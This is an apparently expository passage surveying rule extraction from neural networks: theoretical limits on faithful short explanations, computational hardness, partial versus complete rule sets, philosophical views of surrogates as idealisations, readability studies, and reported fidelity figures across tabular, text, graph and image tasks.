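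Suppose a language model recites an article of a legal code when given its number. No short program can produce the text from the number alone, so let C(y|x) be 10,000 bits. If the model recites the article with near certainty, −log Q(y|x) is close to zero, and the explanation has to supply almost all of the 10,000 bits. At 7 bits per character, that is about 1,425 characters, leaving the constant aside, so the explanation in effect has to contain the article. A model that had never learned the text would give it a tiny probability, so −log Q(y|x) would be large and the inequality would not constrain the explanation's length.

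For one input, the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than the output itself. A program can always produce y by storing it outright, so C(y|x) never exceeds the length of y by more than a constant. Suzuki and Wang extend the result to global explanations, adding that a global explanation must be at least about as long as the explanation for any single input.

For a yes/no classifier, an explanation of almost no length satisfies the inequality. For each input, one of two tiny programs, "print yes" or "print no", produces the correct answer, so C(y|x) is at most a small constant, whatever the task. Credit scoring, diagnosis and most other tasks on which researchers have tested rule extraction are yes/no classifications.

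The inequality does constrain explanations of classifiers if we take many cases together. Suppose a network correctly diagnoses 1,000 patients, and no program shorter than 1,000 bits can compute those diagnoses from the patients' records. An exact rule set for the network would compute them, so it needs about 1,000 bits. This is the complexity gap applied to a list of answers. Suzuki and Wang point out that one can also append the values of a system's internal units to its output. With these values included, even a yes/no network has a long output, and the inequality also limits explanations of its internal workings.

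The code and weights of a modern language model are a complete explanation of it. Suzuki and Wang estimate that a person reading non-fiction day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year. A model with 7 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes 56 billion bits, which would take 14 years to read. Suzuki and Wang put the record for memorised digits of pi, 70,000, at no more than 233,000 bits. A person could read the 557,000 bits that a random function of 20 inputs needs for 90% fidelity in little more than an hour at that speed, but that is more than twice as many bits as the memorisation record.

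The argument applies only to complete faithfulness. The theorem doesn't cover an explanation that gives even one wrong probability for one input, and Suzuki and Wang leave limits on nearly faithful explanations to future work. They conclude that explanations should cover only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use. That may be good advice, but the theorem supports it only by ruling out complete faithfulness.

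### When small trees can come close

Rules and trees are a more restricted language than computer programs, so one can say more about what they can approximate. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, start from a yes/no classifier and a family of simple tests for building decision trees. They measure a tree by its depth, the largest number of tests on any path. Provided the tests are simple enough, in the technical sense of having a finite VC dimension (the size of the largest set of points that the tests can separate in every possible way), exactly one of the following is true:

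- For some distribution of inputs, every tree has an error above some fixed level.
- Trees can come as close to the classifier as anyone likes, but no limit on their depth follows from the accuracy required, because some distributions need deeper trees than others.
- A single depth is enough for every distribution and every level of accuracy.

A classifier that outputs yes for points inside a circle illustrates all of these. If the tests use only a point's height, no tree can separate an inside point from an outside point at the same height. If the tests can use any straight line, trees can approximate the circle as closely as required, but Bressan and colleagues expect them to get deeper as the data concentrate near the circle. If no data fall in a gap just outside the circle, a polygon drawn through the gap separates the two groups perfectly, with one test per side. The polygon needs 11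 sides if the gap is 5% of the circle's radius, 23 if it is 1%, and 223 if it is 0.01%.

Ordinary rules have the same trouble with a very simple network. Suppose a network approves a loan whenever the applicant's income is higher than their debts, and both range evenly and independently from €0 to €100,000. Ordinary rules can only compare each amount with a fixed threshold. Nine rules, of the form "income is at least €10,000 and debts are below €10,000" and so on up to €90,000, match the network on 95% of applicants. The errors are all on people whose income and debts lie in the same €10,000 band. If everyone's income is within €1,000 of their debts, most applicants have both amounts in the same band, and the fidelity of the same nine rules falls to about 52%. More thresholds would fix this, but fidelity would fall again in a population whose incomes and debts were even closer. The rules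 that Kodavanti and colleagues evolved can compare income with debts directly, and a rule that does so is exact for every population.

The theorem has a surprising consequence: if the required accuracy puts any limit on the depth a tree needs, even a very generous one, then a constant depth is enough for every level of accuracy. But that constant may be too large to be useful to a reader. Every network with 20 on/off inputs has one, because a tree of depth 20 can test all the inputs, and such a tree can have more than a million leaves. The theorem separates classifiers that need unlimited depth from those that don't, and very few of the latter have trees a reader could follow. Bressan and colleagues also don't address how long it would take to find a good tree.

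In *Partially Interpretable Models with Guarantees on Coverage and Accuracy*, Frost, Lipton and colleagues (2024) instead give up the requirement that the rules cover every case. They put a short decision list, a list of rules applied in order, in front of the black box, which decides only the cases the rules don't cover. This avoids Rudin's argument, because rules that need not cover every case can be right on all the cases they do cover. For the five-input majority vote, "inputs 1 to 3 are all on, so yes" and "inputs 1 to 3 are all off, so no" cover only a quarter of the input combinations but always agree with the unit. The three pair rules, with a default, cover every combination but are wrong on nearly a fifth of them.

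Coverage then has to be weighed along with size and error. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) criticises Frost and colleagues' comparison of methods. For each method, they reported the largest model whose error stayed within 0.005 of the black box's, so they compared methods at different coverages. This allowance also permits a higher error rate on the covered cases when coverage is lower. If a list covers 40% of cases, its error rate on them can exceed the black box's by 1.25 percentage points, but if it covers 10%, the limit is 5 points. When *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* compared carefully tuned decision lists and trees at the same coverage, it found no evidence that either was better.

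### Why a good short rule set may be hard to find

Even if a single rule describes a network exactly, finding that rule may be impractical. For example, a network with 60 on/off inputs might output yes for only one combination. A query-based method can only try combinations, and on average it has to try half of the 2⁶⁰ to find the right one. At a million per second, that takes about 18,000 years.

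Access to the weights doesn't always make a network's rules easy to find. Units can compute "and", "or" and "not", so a network can carry out any calculation that a fixed circuit can, including multiplication. One can therefore build a network that outputs yes only when its inputs are the digits of the two prime factors of a given large number, with the smaller factor first. Its exact rule set is a single rule listing those digits. Anyone who could find that rule from the weights could factor the number, and there is no known fast way to do that on an ordinary computer.

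Checking a rule set can be just as hard. The smallest possible rule set has no rules and outputs no by default, so it matches a network exactly when no input makes the network output yes. If the network computes a logical formula, checking this match means determining whether any combination of values makes the formula true. This is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of a problem for which nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases. A program that always found the shortest exact rule set would also solve this problem, because it would return the empty set exactly when the formula can never be true. Similarly, Vidal and Schiffer showed that checking whether a tree matches a random forest on every input is NP-hard.

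These results matter most to someone who wants a guarantee. For both the lock and the factoring network, the rule "always no" is wrong on only one input, so its measured fidelity is practically perfect. The fidelity of a given rule set is also easy to estimate. With 10,000 random cases, the estimate will be within about one percentage point of the true figure 95% of the time, regardless of the network's size.

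Finding the best short rule set is difficult even when it only has to agree approximately with the network. There are about 2¹⁶⁰ ways to write ten rules of three conditions over 20 inputs, far too many to test one by one. Rudin notes that finding the best balance of error and size is computationally hard in general. Greedy methods avoid the full search, but she warns that they might use 200 conditions where five would give the same accuracy. Particular cases can be much easier than the worst case. For example, CORELS found the best list for the Broward County data in under a minute, using theorems to discard most of the possible lists without examining them.

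A low fidelity score can therefore mean either that the network has no good short rule set or that the search missed one. On Hemker and colleagues' XOR task, C5.0's greedy search missed a short, fairly faithful rule set that column generation found from the same network's outputs. C5.0's result alone could have led someone to conclude wrongly that the network was too complex for rules.

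## The case for rules that describe only part of the network

A clerk who reads a short summary of a credit network may only want to know how it treats new clients, or whether a higher income can ever count against someone. Few readers want to reproduce every decision the network makes. Some philosophers and computer scientists defend short rule sets for this reason. They accept that a short rule set is usually false as a copy of the network, but argue that it can still answer one question about the network correctly. The reader has to know which question it answers.

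### What "one aspect" can mean

A rule set that captures "one aspect" of a network may cover a region of inputs, one output class, the influence of one feature, or the network's average behaviour without the exceptions. The majority vote among five on/off inputs shows how much these aspects differ.

| What the description selects | Example for the five-input vote | How well it holds |
|---|---|---|
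| A region of inputs | When inputs 1 and 2 are on, the output is yes if any other input is on, and otherwise no | Right on all 8 patterns in the region, with no answer for the other 24 |
| One output class | If inputs 1 to 3 are all on, the output is yes | Right on all 4 patterns it covers, out of 16 that give a yes |
| One feature's influence | Turning on input 1 never changes a yes to a no | True for all 16 settings of the other inputs |
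| Average behaviour | Yes if at least two of inputs 1 to 3 are on, and otherwise no | Right on 26 of 32 patterns |

Only the last description is ever wrong, and it is also the only one that gives an answer for every input.

In a yes-or-no task, a complete account of when the network outputs yes also covers when it outputs no. Describing only one class therefore shortens the explanation only if the account is one-sided, listing either conditions that guarantee the output, as in the table, or conditions that the output requires. An applicant who wants to be sure of approval needs to know a condition that refusal requires. In the rules that Mues and colleagues extracted, refusal requires savings of €12.40 or less, so an applicant with more than that can't be refused.

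A statement about one feature's influence may not predict the output for any particular case. Averages can also hide an influence completely. In the network that outputs yes when exactly one of two switches is on, turning on the first switch always changes the output. Half of these changes are from no to yes and half are from yes to no, so the average effect is zero.

An ordinary fidelity score measures average behaviour. It suits a reader who doesn't mind missing the exceptions, but the exceptions can be the most important cases. For example, Lal and Mithal's shortened rule list for nursery applications missed almost half of the network's mistakes.

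### Toy models of a model

Scientists often explain things with descriptions they know to be false. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure and volume of a gas to its quantity and temperature. It treats the gas as particles that never interact, although real gas particles do. Philosophers call such a deliberate falsehood an idealisation.

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, uses the gas law to answer objections like Rudin's. Critics argue that a surrogate gives little real understanding because it computes a different function from the network and sometimes disagrees with it. Fleisher accepts both facts but rejects the conclusion. The gas law also misdescribes how gases work and gives wrong answers under some conditions, yet students who learn it understand gases better. It helps that physicists know where the law stops working.

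Fleisher names some signs that a falsehood in a model is a useful idealisation rather than a mistake. The falsehood may make the model simple enough to grasp, draw attention to factors that make no difference, or suppress some real causal patterns so that another becomes visible. His main example is LIME, but the same signs apply to rule sets. But a rule set may omit a feature either because the network ignores it or to keep the rules simple even though the feature matters. The last rule in the table omits inputs 4 and 5, and the reader can't tell from the rule which reason applies.

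Páez (2024), in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, compares surrogate models such as rule lists and small trees to the toy models of science, such as Boyle's law, which are extremely simple and highly idealised. But he denies that surrogates are idealisations in either of the two usual senses. A Galilean idealisation simplifies a calculation that is currently too hard, and scientists expect to put the detail back later. Putting all the detail back into a surrogate would turn it into the network. An Aristotelian idealisation keeps only the true causes of a phenomenon. Páez thinks surrogates can't do this, because many different ones may match the same network equally well.

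Páez therefore judges surrogates as tools. He holds that people understand a network when they can correctly work out what it would do if things were different, and can connect its features to things they recognise in the world. A toy surrogate has to approximate the network "to a reasonable degree", and its designers have to test with users whether it is readable. Designers often skip such tests. In a survey Páez cites of 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations, only 36 included user studies.

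Páez's best example is a decision tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted from a random forest that classifies patients as having a high or low risk of type 2 diabetes. In a user study, people correctly answered more questions about high-risk groups of patients with the tree than with a rule list. Páez suggests that patients could also use the tree to see that lower cholesterol and less smoking together affect their classification. He acknowledges that the tree shows correlations, not causes, so patients can't use it to learn whether those changes would prevent diabetes.

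Two of his other examples fit the account less well: a list of rules for predicting strokes and a checklist for deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Their designers built both from data, so they are readable alternatives to a complex model, not descriptions of one. The checklist used only age and past failures to appear in court and did as well as random forests with 64 features. That supports Rudin's advice to train a readable model in the first place.

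Páez doesn't say what degree of approximation is reasonable, and his own test of understanding is hard for a surrogate to pass, because a what-if question involves two outputs, one before the change and one after it. If a tree matches the forest on 90% of patients as they are and on 90% of the same patients after a change in their habits, it could be wrong about at least one of the two outputs for up to 20% of them.

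### Checking what the rules leave out

The main objection to the comparison with science is that scientists check their idealisations against a fuller theory. Sullivan (2024) explains in *SIDEs* how this works for the gas law. Physicists can derive a series of corrections to the law from a theory that includes the interactions between particles. The corrections become vanishingly small at low pressure and high temperature. The theory therefore shows that the interactions hardly matter under those conditions, and where they start to matter.

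Her example of a failed idealisation is a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the modellers let nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This distorted the comparison people wanted to make by attributing too much of the pollution to farms, and the modellers later removed the limit.

Sullivan proposes tests that a surrogate would have to pass. The strictest requires it to give the same output as the original model on every input, which a short rule set usually can't do. Another, which she calls elimination, removes from the input the features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant and checks whether the original model still makes the same decision. A weaker version of either test requires success only with some minimum probability. She thinks this may be good enough for debugging, but many users want the actual reason for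 a decision, not the most probable one. She knows of no experiment that carries out the elimination test on LIME or SHAP, the methods she examines most closely.

The elimination test is easy to run on the five-input vote. The rule "at least two of inputs 1 to 3" omits inputs 4 and 5, so we can try every combination of those two and check whether the unit's output changes. The output stays the same only when the first three inputs are all on or all off, which covers 8 of the 32 patterns. The rule therefore passes the test on only 25% of patterns, although its fidelity is 81.25%.

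This example also suggests a reply to Sullivan. The network itself contains everything the rules omit, and anyone who can query it can vary the omitted features to check their effect. Since this check is often easy, her objection is to how people use surrogates. The reply is only partly successful, because queries show how the network behaves only on the inputs someone tries. The theory of gases also explains why the gas law fails at high pressure, so physicists can predict where it will fail, whereas users of a rule set have to find its limits by measurement.

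Another reply, drawn from Páez's view, is to drop the claim that the rules identify what made the difference and judge them only by whether they help people handle the network better. This is a fair standard for a tool, but a user study won't detect a harmful omission unless some of its questions involve the omitted features.

Sullivan also points out that people who use the gas law generally know enough physics to see where it simplifies. Loan applicants and patients know much less about the model used to assess them, so an explanation has to make its purpose and limits clear to them. Anyone providing a rule set would at least need to report which inputs it covers, its error rate on them, and whether the features it omits are irrelevant or merely left out.

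### Rules with measured limits

*EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) attaches such limits to each rule. (This is a different Zhou from the one who wrote about the fidelity-accuracy dilemma.) Its rules describe the scores that a local explanation method gives to individual words, not the network's outputs. In the paper's main example, a language model correctly classifies a film review as positive, and SHAP gives the word "memorable" a score of 0.48 on a scale from −1 to 1. A reader might conclude that the model relies heavily on very positive words. *EXSUM* turns this into an exact rule: every word at least as positive as "memorable" has a score between 0.48 and 1. It then measures three properties of the rule.

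- Coverage is the share of all words to which the rule applies. Here it is 1.6%.
- Validity is the share of those words whose scores fall in the stated range. Here it is 3.1%.
- Sharpness measures how narrow the range is. It is roughly the probability that the score of a randomly chosen word falls outside the range, which here is 99.8%.

The rule is very precise but almost always wrong. Widening its range to between −0.01 and 1 raises validity to 90.4%, but sharpness drops to 28.6% because most words of any kind have scores in that range. If only validity were reported, the wider rule would look like a real finding.

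Zhou and colleagues then wrote nine rules that together cover every word, aiming for about 90% validity. On 1,910 sentences not used to write the rules, validity was 89.4% and sharpness 26.2%. The ranges were so wide that random scores would have fallen in them about three quarters of the time, so Zhou and colleagues describe their understanding as crude. The rule for strongly negative adjectives had a sharpness of about 84%, but the rule for weakly positive words had only 11%. Zhou and colleagues had expected common words such as "the" and "of" to have scores near zero, but only 64% of these scores were between −0.05 and 0.05.

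For a second model, which judges whether two questions mean the same thing, eleven rules written by hand had a validity of 90.0%. An automatic method that made a separate rule for each word produced more than 2,000 rules, but on new sentences these covered only 82.3% of words and had a validity of 84.4%, at about the same sharpness. The eleven rules could take into account whether a word appears in both questions, which rules about single words can't. Each hand-written set took about three hours of human work.

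Even a rule with perfect coverage, validity and sharpness would describe only SHAP's scores, which may misrepresent the network. But coverage and validity apply equally well to rules about the network's outputs, where validity is the rule's fidelity on the cases it covers. The concern behind sharpness applies there too, because a rule may score no better than always giving the same answer.

### Short descriptions of small regions

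Restricting a description to one region of the input space can make it far shorter. An exact description of a majority vote among 21 inputs takes 352,716 ordinary rules. In the region where the first ten inputs are on, the output is yes whenever any of the other eleven is on, which takes only eleven rules of one condition each. But that region contains only about 0.1% of the possible input patterns.

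Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, studies this difference in general. He first proves that, for a given length, the best local explanations have on average no more error than the best global one. Error here means the largest error anywhere in the area an explanation describes. The proof is simple, because one can always use the global explanation locally. It shows only that local explanation is no harder than global explanation, so the two could still be equally hard.

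Rao's stronger result concerns networks whose numerical output never changes by more than the distance the inputs move. With ten inputs, describing such a network to within 0.1 everywhere can take about a million bits. Within a distance of 0.1 from one particular case, the network's output for that case, a single number, is enough. Rao states that the length needed grows only with the logarithm of the region's radius, whatever its size, but his proof is sound only for small regions. For larger ones, it divides the region into many parts and does not count the bits needed to store a value for each. If the result held for every size, it would apply to a region containing the whole input space, so every such network would have a very short global description, which contradicts the million-bit figure.

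A local explanation is short mainly because it covers so little. With ten inputs between 0 and 1, a ball of radius 0.1 fills at most about one four-billionth of the input space, though it may contain a larger share of real cases because they cluster together. Páez adds that people can't safely generalise from local explanations unless they already have some idea of how the model works as a whole.

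In *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets*, Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022) fit a tree-based surrogate to a model's answers and turn its paths into rules. The user sets the fidelity, coverage and length that each rule should have, and how finely it may divide the features. The program displays the rules as a tree, with conditions on the same feature lined up. A reader can start with one broad condition and open up the rules beneath it, or look for two similar rules that lead to different outputs. Because each rule describes only a subset of the cases, Yuan and colleagues measure fidelity for each subset separately.

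In a test of the display, 24 volunteers read the rules with very few mistakes. Seven experts from a private bank were also observed using the system on financial data. This is good evidence that people can read the rules, but it doesn't show that they can predict what the model will do.

Choosing regions by their measured fidelity also carries a statistical risk. A rule whose true fidelity is 90% will match the model on all of 20 test cases about 12% of the time. A program that examines hundreds of narrow rules and keeps those with perfect scores will therefore keep some whose scores were due to chance, unless someone retests them on new cases.

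### When rules should stay silent

A partial rule set gives no answer outside the regions it covers. Wang and Lin's hybrid models, like those of Frost and colleagues, leave the remaining cases to a black box. Wang and Lin balance accuracy and size against transparency, which *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* defines as the share of cases that the readable part handles. In these models, the rules make the decisions in the region they cover, so they describe those decisions exactly. A partial explanation of an existing network isn't guaranteed to be exact, because the network still makes every decision.

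Suppose a lender has two rule sets that describe the same network. The partial set covers 70% of applicants and matches the network on 99% of them, while the complete set covers everyone and has a fidelity of 90%. For 1,000 applicants, the results are:

| | Partial rules | Complete rules |
|---|---|---|
| Same output as the network | 693 | 900 |
| Different output | 7 | 100 |
| No output | 300 | 0 |

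The complete set gives 207 more right answers and 93 more wrong ones than the partial set. If s is the harm to the user from a missing answer and w is the harm from a wrong one, the partial set is better when 7w + 300s is less than 100w, or when s is less than 0.31w. The partial set is clearly better for someone who can run the network on the uncovered applicants, because s is then small, but s is much larger for someone who has only the printed rules.

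The totals don't show that the partial set is more reliable where it applies. On the 700 applicants it covers, the complete set's fidelity could be anywhere from 85.7%, if all 100 of its errors are among them, to 100%, if all the errors are among the other 300. A fair comparison has to test both sets on the same applicants. One could also give the partial set a default answer for the other 300. If the default matched the network on 69% of them, the combined set would reach 90% overall, and its users would still know which answers to trust more.

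Partial rules suit someone who will act on a single answer, such as an adviser telling an applicant how the network will treat them. They also suit anyone who wants a guarantee, because a method such as Thrun's may be able to prove that a particular rule holds throughout its region. A fidelity of 99% is not a guarantee, and no method can prove a complete rule set that is wrong on a tenth of applicants. The uncovered cases are also useful for debugging, since the network's behaviour there may be unusually complicated.

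Complete rules are better for questions about the whole population. A lender can use them to estimate the share of applicants the network approves to within 10 percentage points. The partial rules leave a range of about 31 points, because the network might approve all of the other 300 applicants or none of them. A lender who plans to replace the network with rules also needs them to cover every applicant.

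An auditor checking for discrimination has reason to distrust both the partial and the complete rules. If 50 of the 1,000 applicants belong to a minority, all 50 could be among the 300 that the partial rules leave out. The complete rules could be wrong about all 50 and still have at least 90% fidelity overall. The auditor therefore needs separate coverage and fidelity figures for that group.

With partial rules, a lender can detect some changes in the applicant population without running the network, because coverage drops when more applicants fall outside the rules. Complete rules cover every applicant, so their coverage can't reveal such changes. But if the change is among applicants the partial rules still cover, fidelity can fall while coverage stays the same, and the lender can detect this only by comparing the rules with the network again.

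## How much fidelity is lost at a size people can read

A complete rule set has to be short to be readable, and shortening it can reduce its fidelity, but we can't determine from theory by how much. Measuring the loss requires experiments on how long a rule set can be before people can't use it, and others on how well rule sets of that length match real networks.

### How people cope with longer rule sets

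Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, ran six experiments in which people used a set of rules to answer questions. The researchers wrote the rules by hand to resemble the output of a learning program. The rules recommended food for aliens in three experiments and medicines for aliens in the other three. The researchers invented this setting so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge.

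In three tasks, participants worked out what the rules would recommend for a particular alien, checked whether a given recommendation followed from the rules, and judged whether changing one fact about the alien would change the answer to that check. The researchers recorded how long each answer took, whether it was correct, and how hard the participant found the rules to use.

The rule sets varied between questions in the number and length of their rules, how often the same condition recurred, and how many new concepts the reader had to handle. A new concept is a combination of conditions that the rule set uses as a unit, sometimes with its own name. New concepts affected readers' performance more than repeated conditions did, and the pattern was similar across the tasks and in both settings.

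*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier paper on the same kind of experiment, estimates the size of these effects. If its coefficients are in seconds, each extra line added 3.8 seconds to an answer in one setting and 3.3 in the other, while each extra concept added 8.4 and 4.6. Accuracy fell only slightly as the rule sets grew, so people mostly took longer on harder rule sets but still answered correctly.

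Rule sets that save space by naming combinations of conditions give readers new concepts to learn, and the number of rules doesn't reflect that work. To use the last of the 31 m-of-n rules for the network with 125 inputs, a reader would have to learn what 30 hidden units stand for.

Huysmans and colleagues, in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), found that people answering questions about credit scoring were less accurate and less confident when the model was larger. They did best with decision tables. But in a study by Kulesza and colleagues, which Lage and colleagues cite, people formed a more accurate idea of a recommendation system when its explanations were more complete.

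None of these studies gives a length at which a rule set stops being readable. They also test whether people can apply the rules to one case, which is easier than seeing what the rules imply for every case. Without a measured length, Craven and Shavlik's limit of 15 tests for TREPAN is a reasonable yardstick. It allows at most 16 rules if every test has two outcomes.

### Tables with few features

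On small tables of data, rule sets of about that length can match a model almost perfectly. *Fidex and FidexGlo* (Bologna, Boutay and colleagues, 2025) extracts rules from networks whose first layer rounds each feature to one of a fixed number of levels, so the boundaries between classes can lie only at known thresholds. For each training case, the program starts with an empty rule and keeps adding the threshold condition that raises fidelity most, aiming for a rule that matches the network on every training case it covers. It then selects the rules with the widest coverage until they cover all the training cases.

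The researchers tried this on four datasets with 4 to 54 features, explaining groups of 25 small networks whose outputs are combined. The rule sets had between 4.5 and 21.2 rules on average, and their fidelity on held-out cases ranged from 97.8% to 99.8%. The easiest task was predicting divorce from 54 yes-or-no features. For a support vector machine trained on this task, 2.4 rules on average, with one condition each, gave a fidelity of 99.5%, so one or two of the features are nearly enough to predict the answer.

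These figures may slightly overstate the fidelity a reader would get from the printed rules alone. The rules have no order of priority, and a case can satisfy rules for different classes. When that happens, the program keeps the rules that match the network's answer and discards the others, which a reader without the network can't do.

### Sparse records of spending

The personality forest from Ramon and colleagues' bank data is much harder to summarise. Most of its 578 features record a person's spending in one of 285 categories, and the average person spent money in only 44 of them. Such data are called sparse because most entries are zero. Ramon and colleagues mention a more extreme case, a model that used 55,814 Facebook pages, of which the average user had liked 170. A rule about liking one page doesn't apply to users who never liked it, so explaining a large share of the decisions takes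 many rules.

Ramon and colleagues limited their trees to a depth of three, which gave two or three rules and a default for each of the five traits. Fidelity ranged from 72.1% to 81.6%, compared with 55.6% to 61.0% for a random explanation.

That comparison makes the rules look better than they are. The random explanation labels people "high" as often as the forest does but chooses them at random, and giving everyone the default label matches the forest more often. The forest labels between 27% and 33% of people "high", depending on the trait, so the default alone matches it on 66.7% to 73.4% of people. The rules improve on the default by between 3.7 percentage points, for openness, and 11.8, for extraversion. They correct between 12% and 35% of the cases where the default disagrees with the forest.

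Some of the remaining disagreement may not be worth explaining, because the forests had probably learned some noise. They ranked people only a little better than chance, with an average score of 0.59 where chance is 0.5. When fidelity is low, Ramon and colleagues suggest merging related features, such as combining individual merchants into "fast food". That should help if the forest treats those merchants alike.

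### Text

Text is sparse too, but a single word can be strong evidence. *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models* (Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans, 2018) explains a network that sorts newsgroup posts into four topics: space, medicine, electronics and cryptography. The network has 30,346 inputs, one for each word, and two hidden layers of 100 units. For each topic, a rule learner produced a list of rules that separates the posts the network assigns to that topic from the rest.

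Sushil and colleagues report a fidelity of 0.80, but this is an F-score, which combines the share of the network's positive cases that the rules find with the share of the rules' positive cases that the network also labels positive. Ordinary fidelity, the share of posts on which the rules and the network agree, can be calculated for three topics from their counts of the posts each rule covers. Using rules built from the words to which the network was most sensitive, 13 rules match the network on 94.7% of posts for space, 19 rules on 90.6% for medicine, and 16 rules on 88.9% for electronics. Always answering "another topic" would match it on 79.0%, 74.2% and 74.0%, respectively.

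The rules for space are short because a single word such as "orbit", "nasa" or "shuttle" is enough to identify the topic. Electronics has fewer distinctive words, and the network identifies it partly by elimination. One rule for electronics requires the word "used" to be present and eight other words to be absent, including "medication" and "key", which would point to medicine and cryptography.

There are two reasons to discount these figures. The printed counts add up to 1,579 posts, the size of the test set, so the researchers apparently fitted the rules to the same posts they used to score them. They also ran the learner many times with different settings and kept the best result for each topic. Scores varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 10% to 18%.

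The conditions also depend on the network. A condition can require that a word be present and that it push the network either towards or away from the topic the network has chosen. Checking this requires running the network and calculating how its output responds to the word. The calculation uses the chosen topic, so the rule learner's inputs contain some information about the answer it is supposed to predict.

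### Graphs of linked documents

*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* reports results on graphs, where each point has features and links to other points. In a citation graph, the points are scientific papers, the features are the words they contain, and the links are citations. The classifier combines a paper's words with those of papers up to two links away, then computes one weighted sum per topic. It has no hidden units, so it is simpler than most networks.

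For each paper, the method first finds a minimal set of words that guarantees the classifier's answer however the other words change. It then fits a decision tree of depth at most 12, in which each condition tests whether a given word, at a given number of links from the paper, belongs to that set.

On a synthetic graph of 700 points, six rules matched the classifier perfectly. On real citation data, 77 rules reached 90.7% fidelity for Cora and 72 rules reached 83.5% for Citeseer, with eight to ten conditions per rule. For PubMed, 31 rules reached 99.9%. The classifier was right on 99.9% of PubMed papers, compared with 74.4% for Cora and 61.7% for Citeseer, which suggests that the PubMed task was unusually easy or had a fault in its set-up.

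LogicXGNN, an older method, did worse on all three citation graphs despite using more rules. On Citeseer, for example, it used 445 rules and reached a fidelity of 76.6%. Low fidelity in this kind of test can therefore reflect the choice of conditions as much as the model.

Seventy-seven rules are too many to keep in mind, but the ten broadest rules cover 79.8% of the papers in Cora, 85.5% in Citeseer and 98.8% in PubMed. Someone who read only those ten would have no answer for about a fifth of Cora. The study doesn't report the ten rules' fidelity on the papers they do cover. As with the newsgroup posts, nobody can check a rule's conditions without the classifier, and the conditions depend on the classifier's answer.

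### Images

Rule sets for image networks are much longer, sometimes thousands of rules long. Bologna and colleagues applied their method to VGG, a 16-layer image network, after retraining it for three tasks. Each condition in the rules compares the brightness of one pixel with a threshold. The method produced 6,064 rules with 96.4% fidelity for recognising handwritten digits from MNIST, 6,765 rules with 93.1% fidelity for telling happy faces from others, and 1,104 rules with 99.3% fidelity for detecting cracks in buildings.

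The faces needed six times as many rules as the cracks, even though the face images have fewer pixels (2,304 versus 4,096), so the number of inputs doesn't explain these differences. Both tasks have two classes and roughly 30,000 training images. A crack is usually a dark area near the middle of a bright image, and a few pixels are enough to detect it. Faces vary much more, and a smile doesn't always fall on the same pixels.

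Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining CNN Classifications Using Small Patches*, use conditions about small squares of the image as well as single pixels. They train a separate network to estimate, from a square of seven by seven pixels, how likely the whole image is to belong to each class. A condition might then require that the estimated probability of the image being a zero, based on the square at a certain position, be at least 68%. The network they explain receives these estimates together with the image, so it has several thousand inputs.

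This took 1,825 rules for MNIST, 7,277 for faces and 22,233 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Digits and faces are mostly centred and of similar size, while the objects in CIFAR-10 appear at many angles, scales and positions. The average length of the rules hardly changed, staying between 3.2 and 4.0 conditions, but the average rule covered 473 training images in MNIST, 23 in the face data and only six in CIFAR-10.

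Boutay and colleagues give fidelities of 99.1% for MNIST, 91.5% for faces and 76.6% for CIFAR-10, but they count an image as a match if no rule applies to it. That happens for 2.1% of MNIST test images, 16.0% of faces and 24.4% of CIFAR-10 images. As a share of all test images, those for which some rule applies and gives the network's answer make up 96.9% for MNIST, 75.5% for faces and 52.1% for CIFAR-10. All these figures come from a single run.

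A set of 22,233 rules is too long for anyone to read. If the time people take to answer kept rising at the rate measured on short rule sets, a person would need more than six hours to apply even the 6,765 rules for faces to one picture. In practice, a program would find the few rules that apply to an image and display them. The user would then have a local explanation, even though the full rule set is global.

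Neither study reports the fidelity of a short rule set for images, but the coverage figures give a rough idea. Sixteen rules of average coverage would cover at most 12.6% of MNIST's training images, 1.3% of the faces and 0.2% of CIFAR-10. The broadest rules cover more, and one rule for the digit zero covers 3,362 of MNIST's 60,000 training images. Sixteen rules that broad could cover most of the images only if they hardly overlapped, but MNIST's rules do overlap, since the average image satisfies more than 14 of them.

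These rule sets may be longer than necessary. Both methods aim for rules that match the network on every training image they cover, and a method that accepted some mistakes could use broader rules. The length also depends on the kind of condition. Comparing income and debts with fixed thresholds took nine rules for an approximate match, while comparing them with each other took one exact rule. Similarly, a condition on a fixed position has to be repeated for every place a cat's ear might appear.

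### The results side by side

The table collects these results. The last column shows the approximate fidelity of always giving the most common answer, where this can be estimated from the published figures or the class balance. For the patch-based rules, the figure in brackets excludes images to which no rule applies.

| Task | Inputs | Rules | Fidelity | Constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris species | 4 | 4.5 | 99.6% | 33% |
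| Breast cancer | 9 | 14.2 | 99.4% | 65% |
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 34 | 21.2 | 97.8% | 64% |
| Divorce | 54 | 6.6 | 99.8% | 51% |
| Personality from spending, five traits | 578 | 2–3 | 72.1–81.6% | 67–73% |
| Newsgroup posts: space | 30,346 | 13 | 94.7% | 79% |
| Newsgroup posts: medicine | 30,346 | 19 | 90.6% | 74% |
| Newsgroup posts: electronics | 30,346 | 16 | 88.9% | 74% |
| Synthetic graph | 32 per point | 6 | 100% | Unknown |
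| PubMed citations | 500 per paper | 31 | 99.9% | Unknown |
| Citeseer citations | 3,703 per paper | 72 | 83.5% | Unknown |
| Cora citations | 1,433 per paper | 77 | 90.7% | Unknown |
| Cracks in buildings, pixels | 4,096 | 1,104 | 99.3% | 50% |
| MNIST digits, pixels | 784 | 6,064 | 96.4% | 10% |
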